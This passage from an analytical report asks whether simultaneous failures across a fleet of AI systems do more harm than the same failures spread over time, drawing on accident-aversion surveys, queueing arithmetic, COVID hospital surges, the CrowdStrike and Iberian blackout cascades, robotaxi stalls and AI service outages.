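Some officials give large accidents extra weight. Hubert and colleagues (1991) asked 22 senior French administrators to compare a 1-in-10 chance of an accident that kills 10 people with accidents that kill 100 or 1,000. Someone who cared only about the expected number of deaths would consider the first risk as bad as a 1-in-100 chance of 100 deaths or a 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths. The administrators' answers showed strong aversion to the larger accidents. But the administrators were responsible for local safety, and Rheinberger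 and Treich warn that they may have been thinking about other constraints on their decisions.

Carlsson and colleagues (2012) put similar questions about traffic safety to the Swedish public and to public administrators. The public preferred to prevent frequent accidents that each kill one person. About 40% of the administrators agreed, about 40% preferred to prevent rare large accidents, and the rest had no preference. A regulator who relies on colleagues' opinions could therefore overestimate how averse the public is to large accidents.

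### What London Underground passengers thought

In the early 1990s, after a 1987 fire at King's Cross station had killed 31 people, London Underground wanted to know whether preventing a death on its trains was worth more than preventing one on the roads. About half of all Underground deaths could be expected to occur in accidents that killed ten or more people (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013, *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*). If passengers were especially averse to such accidents, the company should have been spending much more on safety.

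In 1994, on the advice of experienced decision-makers, British Rail adopted a value of £2 million for preventing a death where a risk was high, or threatened many people who had little control over it. This was 2.8 times the figure for roads. The decision-makers gave multipliers for six factors, including lack of control, dread and the potential for catastrophe.

In early 1994, researchers for London Underground brought together 30 groups of six to eight people who used both the Underground and cars. The participants discussed the issues in groups but answered the main questions individually. The researchers asked whether 25–30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than 25–30 deaths in separate ones. Of 222 people, 20% thought the single accident was worse and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% wanted to prevent large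 accidents, 46% wanted to prevent small ones, and 31% thought the two equally good.

Passengers put a higher value on preventing a death on the Underground than on the roads. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) found that this premium came entirely from concerns about control, responsibility and whether people had chosen the risk, and that the possibility of a large accident added nothing. The public apparently did want a premium, as British Rail's experts thought, but the experts were apparently wrong to base part of it on the potential for catastrophe.

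Two later surveys, one face to face and one online, gave a similar result. In *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010) found that people did not put a significantly higher value on preventing a death when the accident killed several people. People did put more value on preventing deaths caused by a failure of the railway than on preventing deaths caused by an adult's own irresponsible behaviour.

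### How wording and large numbers affect the answers

All these answers are hypothetical, and few respondents are used to deciding who lives and dies. The wording of a question can also reverse the result. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save exactly 200. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Some respondents read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die, though the outcomes were the same. Druckman (2001) repeated the experiment and added a version that gave both the number saved and the number who would die.

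| Wording | Chose the certain outcome, 1981 | Chose the certain outcome, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 68% |
| Lives saved and deaths | Not asked | 43% |
| Deaths | 22% | 23% |

The certain outcome is the averse choice, so the same policy can look popular or unpopular depending on how a regulator describes it. Surveys about accidents usually count deaths, which may explain some of the 13 results that showed acceptance. This explains the Underground results less well, because that question did not involve a choice between a certain loss and a gamble.

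People also find it hard to respond in proportion to large numbers, a difficulty psychologists call numbing. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that 1,000 deaths may seem less than ten times as bad as 100. This would produce an exponent below 1 even in someone who, on reflection, believes that every death counts the same. Rheinberger's 0.84 may therefore measure how people react to numbers rather than how they think a regulator should count deaths.

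The evidence is thinnest for the largest accidents. Only four of the 19 results involve more than 1,000 deaths. Three of these show acceptance and one shows aversion. In the study that found aversion, Itaoka and colleagues (2006) asked people what they would pay to reduce the risks of generating electricity, including nuclear accidents that would kill between 4,000 and 20,000. Respondents focused on how many people an accident would kill rather than how likely it was.

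### Laboratory experiments since 2020

In more recent experiments, researchers observed what people do, but with small stakes. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 students played a computer game for points that earned them a small bonus. In each of 400 rounds, they chose a house in one of three villages, one of which was safe. In another, a disaster struck about once in 100 rounds and hit 90% of the houses. In the third, a disaster struck about once in 10 rounds and hit 9%. Any particular house in both of these villages had a 0.9% chance of being hit each round, so the two villages differed in much the same way as fleets B and A.

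After their first disaster, 52% of players left the village with rare large disasters, compared with 28% in the village with frequent small ones. Over the whole game, however, players chose the two villages almost equally often, at about 30% of choices each when disasters did moderate damage, and 23% and 25% when they did more damage. The large disasters caused a stronger immediate reaction but no lasting preference for small ones. Some of that stronger reaction may have come from what players could see, because after a small disaster most of the neighbouring houses were undamaged.

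In an experiment in Rome, reported in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, Manghi and Di Cagno (2025) gave 91 participants, mostly students, 20 euros each and a 5% chance of losing it. Participants would pay an average of 2.21 euros to remove the risk when each person faced a separate draw, but 1.92 euros when a single draw decided whether everyone lost. The expected loss was one euro in both cases. People apparently minded the risk slightly less when they would all lose together. But they were protecting their own money, so the result is weak evidence of how they would want a regulator to weigh other people's deaths.

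### Fear of unknown and uncontrollable risks

None of these experiments involved AI, and people's attitudes seem to depend on the hazard. Rheinberger and Treich contrast Itaoka's nuclear study, where people were averse to large accidents, with Rheinberger's road study, where they were not. They point out that nuclear accidents are rare, frightening and beyond an individual's control, whereas drivers face an everyday risk they can partly control. But the accidents in the nuclear study also killed thousands of times as many people, so the difference in attitudes could be due to the kind of hazard, the number of deaths, or both.

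The 1984 experiment with uncertain death tolls is better evidence that people fear an unknown risk, because it used the same kind of choice with and without the uncertainty. The increase of at least 13 percentage points suggests that uncertainty explains some, but far from all, of the support for preventing large accidents. People probably don't always fear unknown risks more, though. Rheinberger and Treich cite studies in which people facing unlikely losses preferred unknown probabilities to known ones.

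The public therefore shows little support for weighting accidents of known and moderate size by the square of their deaths, and more support for stricter limits on risks that people cannot control or that come from someone else's failure. In this respect an AI fleet is more like a reactor than a road, and people may not know in advance how many copies a fault will affect. That uncertainty is mainly a reason to worry about fleet B. But a limit based on control should be just as strict for fleet A, because its patients have no more control than fleet B's.

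## Do simultaneous incidents overwhelm the people who respond?

Failures that happen at the same time do more damage than the same failures spread over time if victims have to wait longer for help. How long they wait depends on response capacity, which is the number of incidents that responders, repairers or hospitals can handle in a given time.

### How the queue grows

Suppose n incidents arrive at the same moment and a team clears c of them a day, one after another. The team starts on one incident immediately, reaches the next after 1/c days, and reaches the last after almost n/c days. The average wait is half of that, n/2c, so the waits add up to

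total waiting ≈ n × n/2c = n²/2c

If 1,000 incidents arrive at once and a team clears 50 a day, the last incident waits 20 days and the average wait is 10 days, for a total of 10,000 incident-days of waiting. If the same incidents arrived at random over a year, about three would come in on a typical day. A team working around the clock would be busy 5% of the time, and the average wait would be under a minute.

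Spreading the incidents evenly over n/c days, rather than a whole year, is enough to eliminate the wait. If they arrive at a steady pace over a shorter period of T days, the total wait is n(n/c − T)/2.

| 1,000 incidents arrive | Average wait | Wait for the last incident | Total waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 days | 20 days | 10,000 incident-days |
| Over one day | 9.5 days | 19 days | 9,500 |
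| Over 10 days | 5 days | 10 days | 5,000 |
| Over 20 days or more | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

For this team, a failure spread over a day is nearly as bad as one that happens within a second, and a failure spread over three weeks is hardly worse than one spread over a year.

Doubling the number of incidents to 2,000 raises the total wait to 40,000 incident-days. If the harm from waiting is proportional to the total wait, it quadruples, but total harm grows by less. Suppose each incident injures one person, which counts as one unit of harm, and each day it waits adds a hundredth of a unit. Then 1,000 incidents cause 1,000 units of direct harm and 100 from waiting, while 2,000 incidents cause 2,000 units of direct harm and 400 from waiting. The total is 2.2 times as large, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.13. An exponent of 2 would make it four times as large. The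 right exponent also depends on capacity, since a team that could clear 5,000 incidents a day would cut the harm from waiting for the first 1,000 from 100 units to one.

Harm often doesn't grow in proportion to waiting time. Someone whose heart has stopped may die within minutes, while a broken payroll system may do no harm until payday. Once a delay has killed everyone in the queue, further delay adds no deaths. The formula applies to fleets whose failures injure people or stop services. It doesn't apply to fleet B as first described, because its patients die before anyone can respond.

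### Hospitals during COVID-19 surges

The best evidence that overload kills comes from the pandemic. In *Association Between Caseload Surge and COVID-19 Survival in 558 U.S. Hospitals*, Kadri, Sun and colleagues (2021) compared how COVID patients fared in crowded and less crowded hospitals between March and August 2020. They scored each hospital for each month on a surge index, whose formula McAlister, Chu and colleagues (2023) give in *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions*:

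surge index = 10 × (w + 2i + 5v) / beds

Here v is the number of COVID patients admitted that month who needed a mechanical ventilator, i is the number who needed intensive care or less invasive breathing support, and w is the number who needed neither. The number of beds is the hospital's capacity before the pandemic. A 200-bed hospital with w = 30, i = 10 and v = 6 would score 10 × (30 + 20 + 30)/200, or 4.

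Kadri and colleagues then estimated how the odds of death compared with those in the less crowded half of hospital-months, adjusting for differences between patients. The last column converts these relative odds into deaths, assuming 15 in 100 patients would have died in a less crowded month.

| Surge index percentile | Odds of death, relative to the lower half | Deaths per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
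| 50th to 75th | 1.11 | 16 |
| 75th to 90th | 1.24 | 18 |
| 90th to 95th | 1.42 | 20 |
| 95th to 99th | 1.59 | 22 |
| Above the 99th | 2.00 | 26 |

Of the 144,116 patients, 25,344 died or went into hospice care. The researchers estimated that 5,868 of the deaths, nearly one in four, were potentially due to surges (95% confidence interval 3,584 to 8,171). The link between surges and deaths was stronger in the summer than in the spring, even though treatment had improved, so doctors' inexperience with a new disease can't easily explain it.

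However, the researchers acknowledge that crowded and less crowded hospitals may have differed in ways their data didn't capture. For example, a full hospital may send milder cases home. The patients it admits are then sicker on average, and more of them die even if their care is just as good. McAlister's group saw signs of such selection in Canada, where patients admitted for illnesses other than COVID during surges were younger and had fewer long-term conditions, but needed more intensive care.

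A follow-up covered 223,380 patients in 620 American hospitals during the Delta wave of 2021. ACP Hospitalist's *One in five COVID-19 deaths during delta wave* (2024) reports that the follow-up attributed about 7,375 deaths to strain, and that large, well-equipped hospitals did no better than small ones. A patient's risk of death rose with the logarithm of the surge index, so a rise from 1 to 10 had the same effect as a rise from 10 to 100. If that is right, the added deaths grow faster than the number of patients but more slowly than the square of that number. One reason could be that a crowded hospital shares its nurses and doctors among more patients, rather than treating patients one after another as the formula assumes.

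2 Minute Medicine's *COVID-19 caseload stress associated with increased mortality across U.S. hospitals* reports that in the follow-up, deaths rose gradually as crowding increased, with no clear threshold. This also casts doubt on the idea that crowding does no harm below a fixed capacity.

Evidence on whether COVID surges harmed patients with other illnesses is mixed. In Alberta and Ontario, McAlister and colleagues found that surges raised death rates among COVID patients but not among people admitted for five other common conditions, such as stroke and heart failure. Their figures leave out anyone who stayed at home because the hospitals were full. In the United States, *Mortality for Time-Sensitive Conditions at Urban vs Rural Hospitals* compared patients without COVID during the pandemic with similar patients before it. At rural hospitals, the pandemic group's odds of dying from sepsis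 were 22% higher when COVID was scarce locally and 54% higher when it was common.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers' Windows computers at once instead of in stages. Affected machines crashed, and someone had to repair each one by hand. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

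If each repair took 15 minutes, the whole job would have taken about two million hours. That was too much for a single team, but thousands of organisations had their own technicians working in parallel, so there was more repair capacity where more machines had failed. Suppose there is one technician for every 200 broken machines, and each technician repairs 32 a day. The last machine then waits about six days, whether 200 machines have failed or 8.5 million. Doubling the number of broken machines only doubles the total waiting time across all of them.

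In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured how the outage affected American hospitals by checking over the internet whether their systems still responded. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 were used directly in patient care, including medical records, scans and fetal monitoring. Among the outages they timed, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than two days.

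Nobody knows how many patients the failure harmed. The researchers had no data on patients and couldn't tell from outside whether a hospital had a working substitute for a system that stopped responding. The failure shows that one fault can disrupt a third of a large sample of hospitals on the same morning, and that most can recover within a day even when people have to make the repairs by hand.

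### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out its traffic lights. Waymo, the city's driverless taxi company, programs its cars to treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote worker for confirmation before it proceeds. The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

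According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That can't be the number of separate cars, because *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, by Jacobs, puts the Bay Area fleet at just over 800. *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, GSMinfo's Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, gives nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

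Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) says, without naming a source, that the company relies on about 70 remote operators. If all 800 cars had requested help at once and each request took a minute, the last car would have waited only about 11 minutes. But a car could need help again at the next unlit junction, and a car stuck in a junction holds up traffic, including other robotaxis. Slow responses can therefore cause new incidents, which the formula leaves out. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, so some cars may have lost contact with the operators.

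The stalled cars also took up city emergency staff's time. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line, on a day when emergency calls rose by 40%. The power cut would have caused many of those calls anyway, but it also stopped the cars, so the city had to deal with them when fewer people were free. Axios warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency routes after an earthquake, flood or fire.

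A smaller stoppage followed on 4 July 2026. Crowds and road closures after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco, some for so long that their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Roadside crews and tow trucks cleared the cars, but even so few blocked traffic for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026), presumably because the crews had to get through the same traffic.

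### Software repairs that pile up

AI can also create a backlog by finding problems faster than people can fix them. The AI company Anthropic uses its models, including Claude Mythos Preview, to search for security flaws in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded the early totals from Anthropic's public dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

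| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Software projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported a net average of about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years to patch, even if no more reports arrived. The comparison isn't exact. The November totals leave out many duplicates that earlier totals included, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Some reports may also be false alarms, and some patches may have gone uncounted.

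In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. A backlog had also formed before reports reached the maintainers. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws the models had flagged.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found it strange that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic now publishes details of individual flaws after a waiting period, but the totals still come from the company, which has an interest in how capable its models appear.

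Firms can fix flaws much faster when the code is their own. Anthropic reported that business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. AI can therefore speed up fixing flaws as well as finding them.

An unpatched flaw harms nobody until someone exploits it, so these figures measure exposure to harm, not harm itself. They also describe a queue whose length Anthropic can partly control by holding reports back, whereas nobody could slow the failures of a malfunctioning fleet that way.

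### What keeps the queue short

Responders can reduce the harm without working faster by taking urgent cases first. If 100 of the 1,000 incidents are urgent and the team starts with those, the urgent cases wait one day on average instead of ten. Total waiting time stays the same, but more of it falls on people who are harmed less by waiting. At a city hearing, Waymo's representatives said they had introduced a similar system, though they declined to say when they would have enough capacity to respond faster.

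Extra staff and help from neighbours raise c. After the CrowdStrike failure, Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and released a repair tool that ran from a USB stick, according to SecurityWeek (2024). Hospitals could have shared patients in 2020, since the most crowded tenth of hospital-months accounted for 54% of COVID admissions. The worst surges hit the Northeast in April and the South and West in July, according to CIDRAP's *COVID-19 surges at US hospitals may have led to 6,000 deaths*. The article quotes the physician Vineet Chopra, who wanted regions to coordinate instead of leaving "every hospital for itself".

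Neighbouring regions can help each other only while some have capacity to spare, and a fault in every copy of a model could cause harm in every region on the same day. But the model's users may live far apart. If a medical model injured 1,000 people who were spread evenly across 500 hospitals, each hospital would receive two more patients and most could probably cope, whereas the same 1,000 patients could overwhelm the hospitals of a single city.

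AI fleets also have an advantage that hospitals lack, because one fix may work for every copy. If engineers need D days to write the fix and can install it everywhere at once, the total wait for n copies is n × D. With 1,000 copies and a two-day fix, that is 2,000 incident-days instead of 10,000, and doubling the fleet only doubles the total wait. After the power cut, Waymo announced a fleet-wide update to give its cars more information about outages, so they could cross unlit junctions more decisively.

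This works only if the copies can still receive the fix. CrowdStrike's customers had to repair crashed machines in person because those machines couldn't install a fix over the internet, and an update can't recharge a flat battery. People the fleet has already injured also still have to wait for a doctor after the fix is sent.

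## Do simultaneous failures exhaust backups and spread?

Simultaneous failures can overload whatever is still working, as well as create a queue for repairs. Suppose ten identical servers share a workload evenly, each running at 70% of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine take over its share and run at 78%. If four fail at once, the remaining six would have to run at 117%, which is more than they can handle, so they fail too. If the same four fail one at a time, and engineers repair each before the next one fails, the load never rises above 78% and users notice nothing.

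In general, if n units each use a fraction u of their capacity and k of them fail, the load on each survivor is

n × u / (n − k)

| Servers that fail at once | Load on each survivor | Servers out of action in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 2 |
| 3 | 100% | 3 |
| 4 | 117% | 10 |

If ten servers each run at 70% of capacity, three can fail at once without affecting users, but a fourth simultaneous failure would bring down all ten. The harm depends on spare capacity, so it can't be calculated by raising the number of failures to a fixed power. If the servers ran at 90%, two failures would be enough to bring them all down.

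Spacing out failures helps only if someone makes repairs between them. If the four servers failed a week apart and nobody fixed them, the fourth failure would still overload the rest. The operator could also prevent the collapse by turning away a seventh of the work, which would leave the six remaining servers running at full capacity.

### Networks that depend on each other

Failures can also spread between systems that do different jobs but need each other. For example, power stations need instructions from the computers that control them, and those computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other in this way. Random links join the nodes, such as individual stations or computers, within each network, and every node depends on one partner in the other network.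 A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the largest connected group of nodes in its own network.

1. A random fraction of the power stations fail, and their partner computers fail with them.
2. Some of the remaining power stations have now lost their connection to the largest group. They fail, and so do their partners.
3. Those losses cut off more computers, which fail along with their own partner power stations.
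4. The process repeats until a round cuts off no more nodes or nothing is left.

Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, a the average number of links per node, and P the fraction still working at the end. For a single network,

P = p(1 − e^(−aP))

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one of a node's links leads to the largest group. In the interdependent pair, a node needs this in both networks, so the term is squared:

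P = p(1 − e^(−aP))²

With an average of four links per node, the equations give these results.

| Nodes that fail initially | Still working, single network | Still working, each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% |

As the initial failure grows, the single network shrinks gradually to nothing, while the pair drops from more than a third of its nodes working to none within one percentage point. In a single network, the nodes that lose their connection weren't holding the largest group together, so the damage stops after one round. In the pair, those nodes' partners also fail, and they may have been holding the other network together. Below the threshold, each round of losses is smaller than the last and the cascade dies out. Above it, the losses continue until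 nothing works.

Buldyrev and colleagues put the threshold at p = 2.4554/a for the pair, compared with 1/a for a single network. When they simulated networks of 128,000 nodes with an initial failure very close to the threshold, some networks kept a large group of working nodes and the others broke up completely.

They also found that hubs, the few nodes with very many links, make interdependent networks more vulnerable to random failures, even though they make a single network more resistant. A hub may depend on a node with few links in the other network, and if that node loses its connection, the hub fails too. For the same average number of links, a network with hubs also has more of these poorly connected nodes.

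All the initial failures in this model happen at once, but the result would be the same if those nodes failed one at a time and stayed broken. Repair changes the result. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, 2016) simulates repairing failed nodes next to the largest working group during the cascade. Above a critical probability of repair, the cascade stopped and the networks recovered fully.

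### What these models leave out

When a line in a power grid fails, its current moves to all the parallel routes, so the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters in 40 areas of the eastern American grid. For each simulated failure, they calculated the average share of generators that a point on the grid could no longer reach, which depends only on the network's shape. They compared this with the size of the blackout in a model of power flow.

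The two measures showed similar trends on average, but their correlation across individual random failures was only 0.21. Many failures that cut off less than 10% of generators by the first measure caused very large blackouts by the second. Models based on shape can therefore underestimate the danger as well as exaggerate it.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, challenged the idea that greater dependence between networks increases danger. They linked a model of the Polish power grid to a communication network, through which a control centre could detect overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before the lines failed. They then increased the share of grid nodes linked in this way, under three assumptions.

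| Assumption | Effect of adding links |
|---|---|
| Communication equipment keeps working in a power cut | Large blackouts become less likely |
| Communication equipment may fail where customers lose power | Large blackouts become less likely, but the benefit is smaller |
| Communication equipment may fail, and this immediately shuts down the power node it controls | Large blackouts become more likely |

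Buldyrev's model assumes that every node fails when its partner fails, which Korkali and colleagues consider far from normal engineering practice. A substation that loses contact with the control centre usually keeps running, and most communication equipment has batteries. The model also leaves out the benefits of being able to control the grid. For AI, the main question is whether a task can continue when the AI stops.

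*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) reports that adding some connections between two networks reduced the chance of a large cascade in one of them by 70%, because the other could absorb excess load, but that adding too many made large cascades more likely again.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 tests these models. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single cause, but the central problem was high voltage.

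Many Spanish generators were holding voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating current without doing useful work. When one disconnected, the voltage rose. Protective devices then disconnected other generators to prevent damage to them, and the voltage rose further. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the full report, describes much of this sequence.

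| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes, and operators damp the swings |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as some wind and solar plants reduce their output |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
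| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France fails and the whole system collapses |

The three main disconnections removed 2,010 megawatts of generation, equal to about 6% of the two countries' combined demand. Within 27 seconds, this loss had grown into a total blackout in both countries, which cut off about 31,500 megawatts of demand, according to Digital Substation.

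The collapse was as abrupt as in Buldyrev's model, where power and communication networks bring each other down, but it had a different cause. Phone failures at power plants and local network companies slowed the restoration but didn't start the cascade. Korkali and colleagues make the same distinction about Italy's 2003 blackout, which communication failures made longer but not more widespread.

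The more detailed power models would also have missed this cascade. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the same study, assumed that voltage stays at its normal level. It also ignored reactive power, which the researchers called "not a particularly good assumption".

Several safeguards were of little use against a fast rise in voltage. Automatic systems disconnected customers as designed, much as the server operator could turn away a seventh of the work. Disconnecting customers helps when there is too little generation, but it couldn't stop generators from disconnecting because of high voltage. Spain also had shunt reactors, devices that lower the voltage, but staff had to switch them on by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Some power plants had protective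 devices that acted at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or without a delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

The earlier power swings had made the grid more vulnerable. Operators damped the swings, but their measures raised the voltage, and they had disconnected some reactors while the voltage was low during the swings. If the response to one disturbance leaves less protection against the next, a sequence of disturbances can do more damage than the last one would have done alone.

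If the disconnections had been hours apart, operators could have switched on the remaining reactors. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of this kind could have prevented the cascade. But the earlier disconnections caused most of the later ones, so the same set could not have happened hours apart.

Links between countries spread the failure and also limited it. Portugal lost all its power even though none of its generators had disconnected before 12:33:18. Heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes that the automatic separation from France protected the rest of Europe. Power from France and Morocco later helped restart the Spanish grid. This supports Korkali and colleagues' conclusion that connections help if engineers can stop failures from passing through them.

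A total collapse is also harder to repair than the loss of one plant, because most power plants need electricity from the grid to start. Only plants with special equipment can start without it, which is called a black start. ENTSO-E (2025) reports that Portugal's two black-start plants succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed. Several Spanish regions failed to restart on their own and had to wait for power from their neighbours. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at about 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00.

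At least seven people died in Spain as a result of the blackout, according to the encyclopedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. Three were members of one family who died of carbon monoxide poisoning, apparently from a faulty home generator, so a backup may have caused nearly half of these deaths.

### Who takes over when an AI fleet stops?

Suppose the medical agents in fleet B all stop working at once, without directly harming anyone. A thousand patients then need care from another source in the same hour, as they would after a deliberate halt. In fleet A, the copies stop one at a time, so each failure leaves only one patient needing care from another source.

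A second copy of the same model makes a poor backup. Suppose the main model and its backup each fail on 1% of tasks. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 task in 10,000. If a tenth of each model's failures come from a shared fault, both fail on about 1 task in 1,000. If they share every fault, both fail on 1 task in 100 and the backup adds nothing.

An older model from the same company may not be a much better backup. *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, in International Business Times, describes errors on 3 September 2026 that affected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 during the same outage. Using several companies didn't fully protect users either. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from more than one provider, had problems because Claude and Grok, a rival model, were failing at the same time. These outages show that different models can become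 unavailable together, but they don't show how often different models make the same wrong decision, which could matter more for a medical agent.

When an AI system fails, human staff may no longer be able to take over, because their employer has cut their numbers or they are out of practice. Suppose a hospital had 20 pharmacists checking 2,000 prescriptions a day, then introduced an AI agent and kept only five of them for difficult cases. If the agent stops, those five can check 500 a day at their old speed, so at least three-quarters of the work has to wait. The hospital could borrow pharmacists from neighbouring hospitals, but not if those hospitals depend on the same agent.

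Reports on the September outage give little idea of how well people coped. International Business Times cites more than 340,000 complaints about ChatGPT on the tracking site Downdetector, but complaints don't show how much work stopped or how much of it staff took over. An automatically generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), counts the loss of access itself as the harm. The services recovered the same day, so many users could wait, and the outage tested their ability to cope much less than a week-long one would.

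### Does moving to a rival overload it?

Users can also switch to another provider, which must then carry the extra load. This resembles the ten-server example, except that providers differ in size. Suppose three providers have 60%, 25% and 15% of the market, and each uses 70% of its capacity.

| Provider that fails | Load on the other two if all its users switch |
|---|---|
| The one with 15% of the market | 82% |
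| The one with 25% | 93% |
| The one with 60% | 175% |

If the largest provider fails, the other two have room for only about 29% of its users, so they could be overloaded even if nothing else goes wrong. *Human Initiated Cascading Failures in Societal Infrastructures* calls failures that spread this way, when people change their demand, "human initiated cascades".

People look for alternatives during an outage. When ChatGPT failed on 10 June 2025, searches for the Chinese model DeepSeek rose by 109% and searches for Claude by 95%, according to Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage*. But someone who searches for a rival doesn't necessarily go on to use it.

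Rival services have also run out of capacity. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reported that a surge in requests overloaded the AI search service Perplexity around the time of a ChatGPT outage. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* reports that Claude failed while ChatGPT users were trying other services. However, Claude's use had been growing for weeks, partly because developers and businesses were adopting it, so the demand didn't come only from a sudden rush of users leaving a failed rival.

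The timing of the September 2026 outages would fit a cascade in which users who left Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that Claude and Grok began to have problems within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern time. ChatGPT followed at 10:43, and all three were working again by 1:07 p.m.

But the companies gave other explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and SpaceX attributed Grok's failure to an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. None of the companies published a detailed account of why the failures coincided. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reported that there was no verified evidence that users moving from Claude had caused a ChatGPT outage. Request counts for that morning could show whether traffic to ChatGPT rose before it failed.

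Even if many users do switch, an overloaded provider can turn some away and keep serving the rest. ChatGPT's website did something similar in 2024, when it showed visitors a message that it was at capacity and offered to notify them when service resumed. Users who are turned away still lose service, so a provider that others rely on as a backup for urgent work would need to reserve capacity for that work in advance.

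## Do economic losses grow faster than the damage?

When an AI provider fails and its users have no good substitute, they mostly lose the output they would have produced during the outage. Economists have studied this kind of loss mainly after natural disasters. They call it indirect loss, meaning the output that people and firms lose until repairs are finished, and distinguish it from direct loss, which is the cost of repairing or replacing what the disaster destroyed.

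*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of the New Orleans Flood Protection System* (Hallegatte, 2006) gives the example of a destroyed factory worth $1 million. The owner would lose $1 million if the factory could be rebuilt immediately, but also loses a year's production if rebuilding takes a year. Similarly, a family that waits a year for a new house loses a year of living in it.

Adding the value of the lost output to the value of the factory can count the same loss twice. If nobody rebuilt the factory, the owner would lose all its future production, but the factory was worth $1 million because of that production. *The Indirect Cost of Natural Disasters* (Hallegatte, 2015) therefore treats lost output as an additional cost only when someone also pays for the rebuilding.

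Hallegatte's simulations suggest that one large disaster can cost about twice as much as ten small ones that together do the same direct damage, because indirect losses can grow faster than direct losses.

### The Louisiana model

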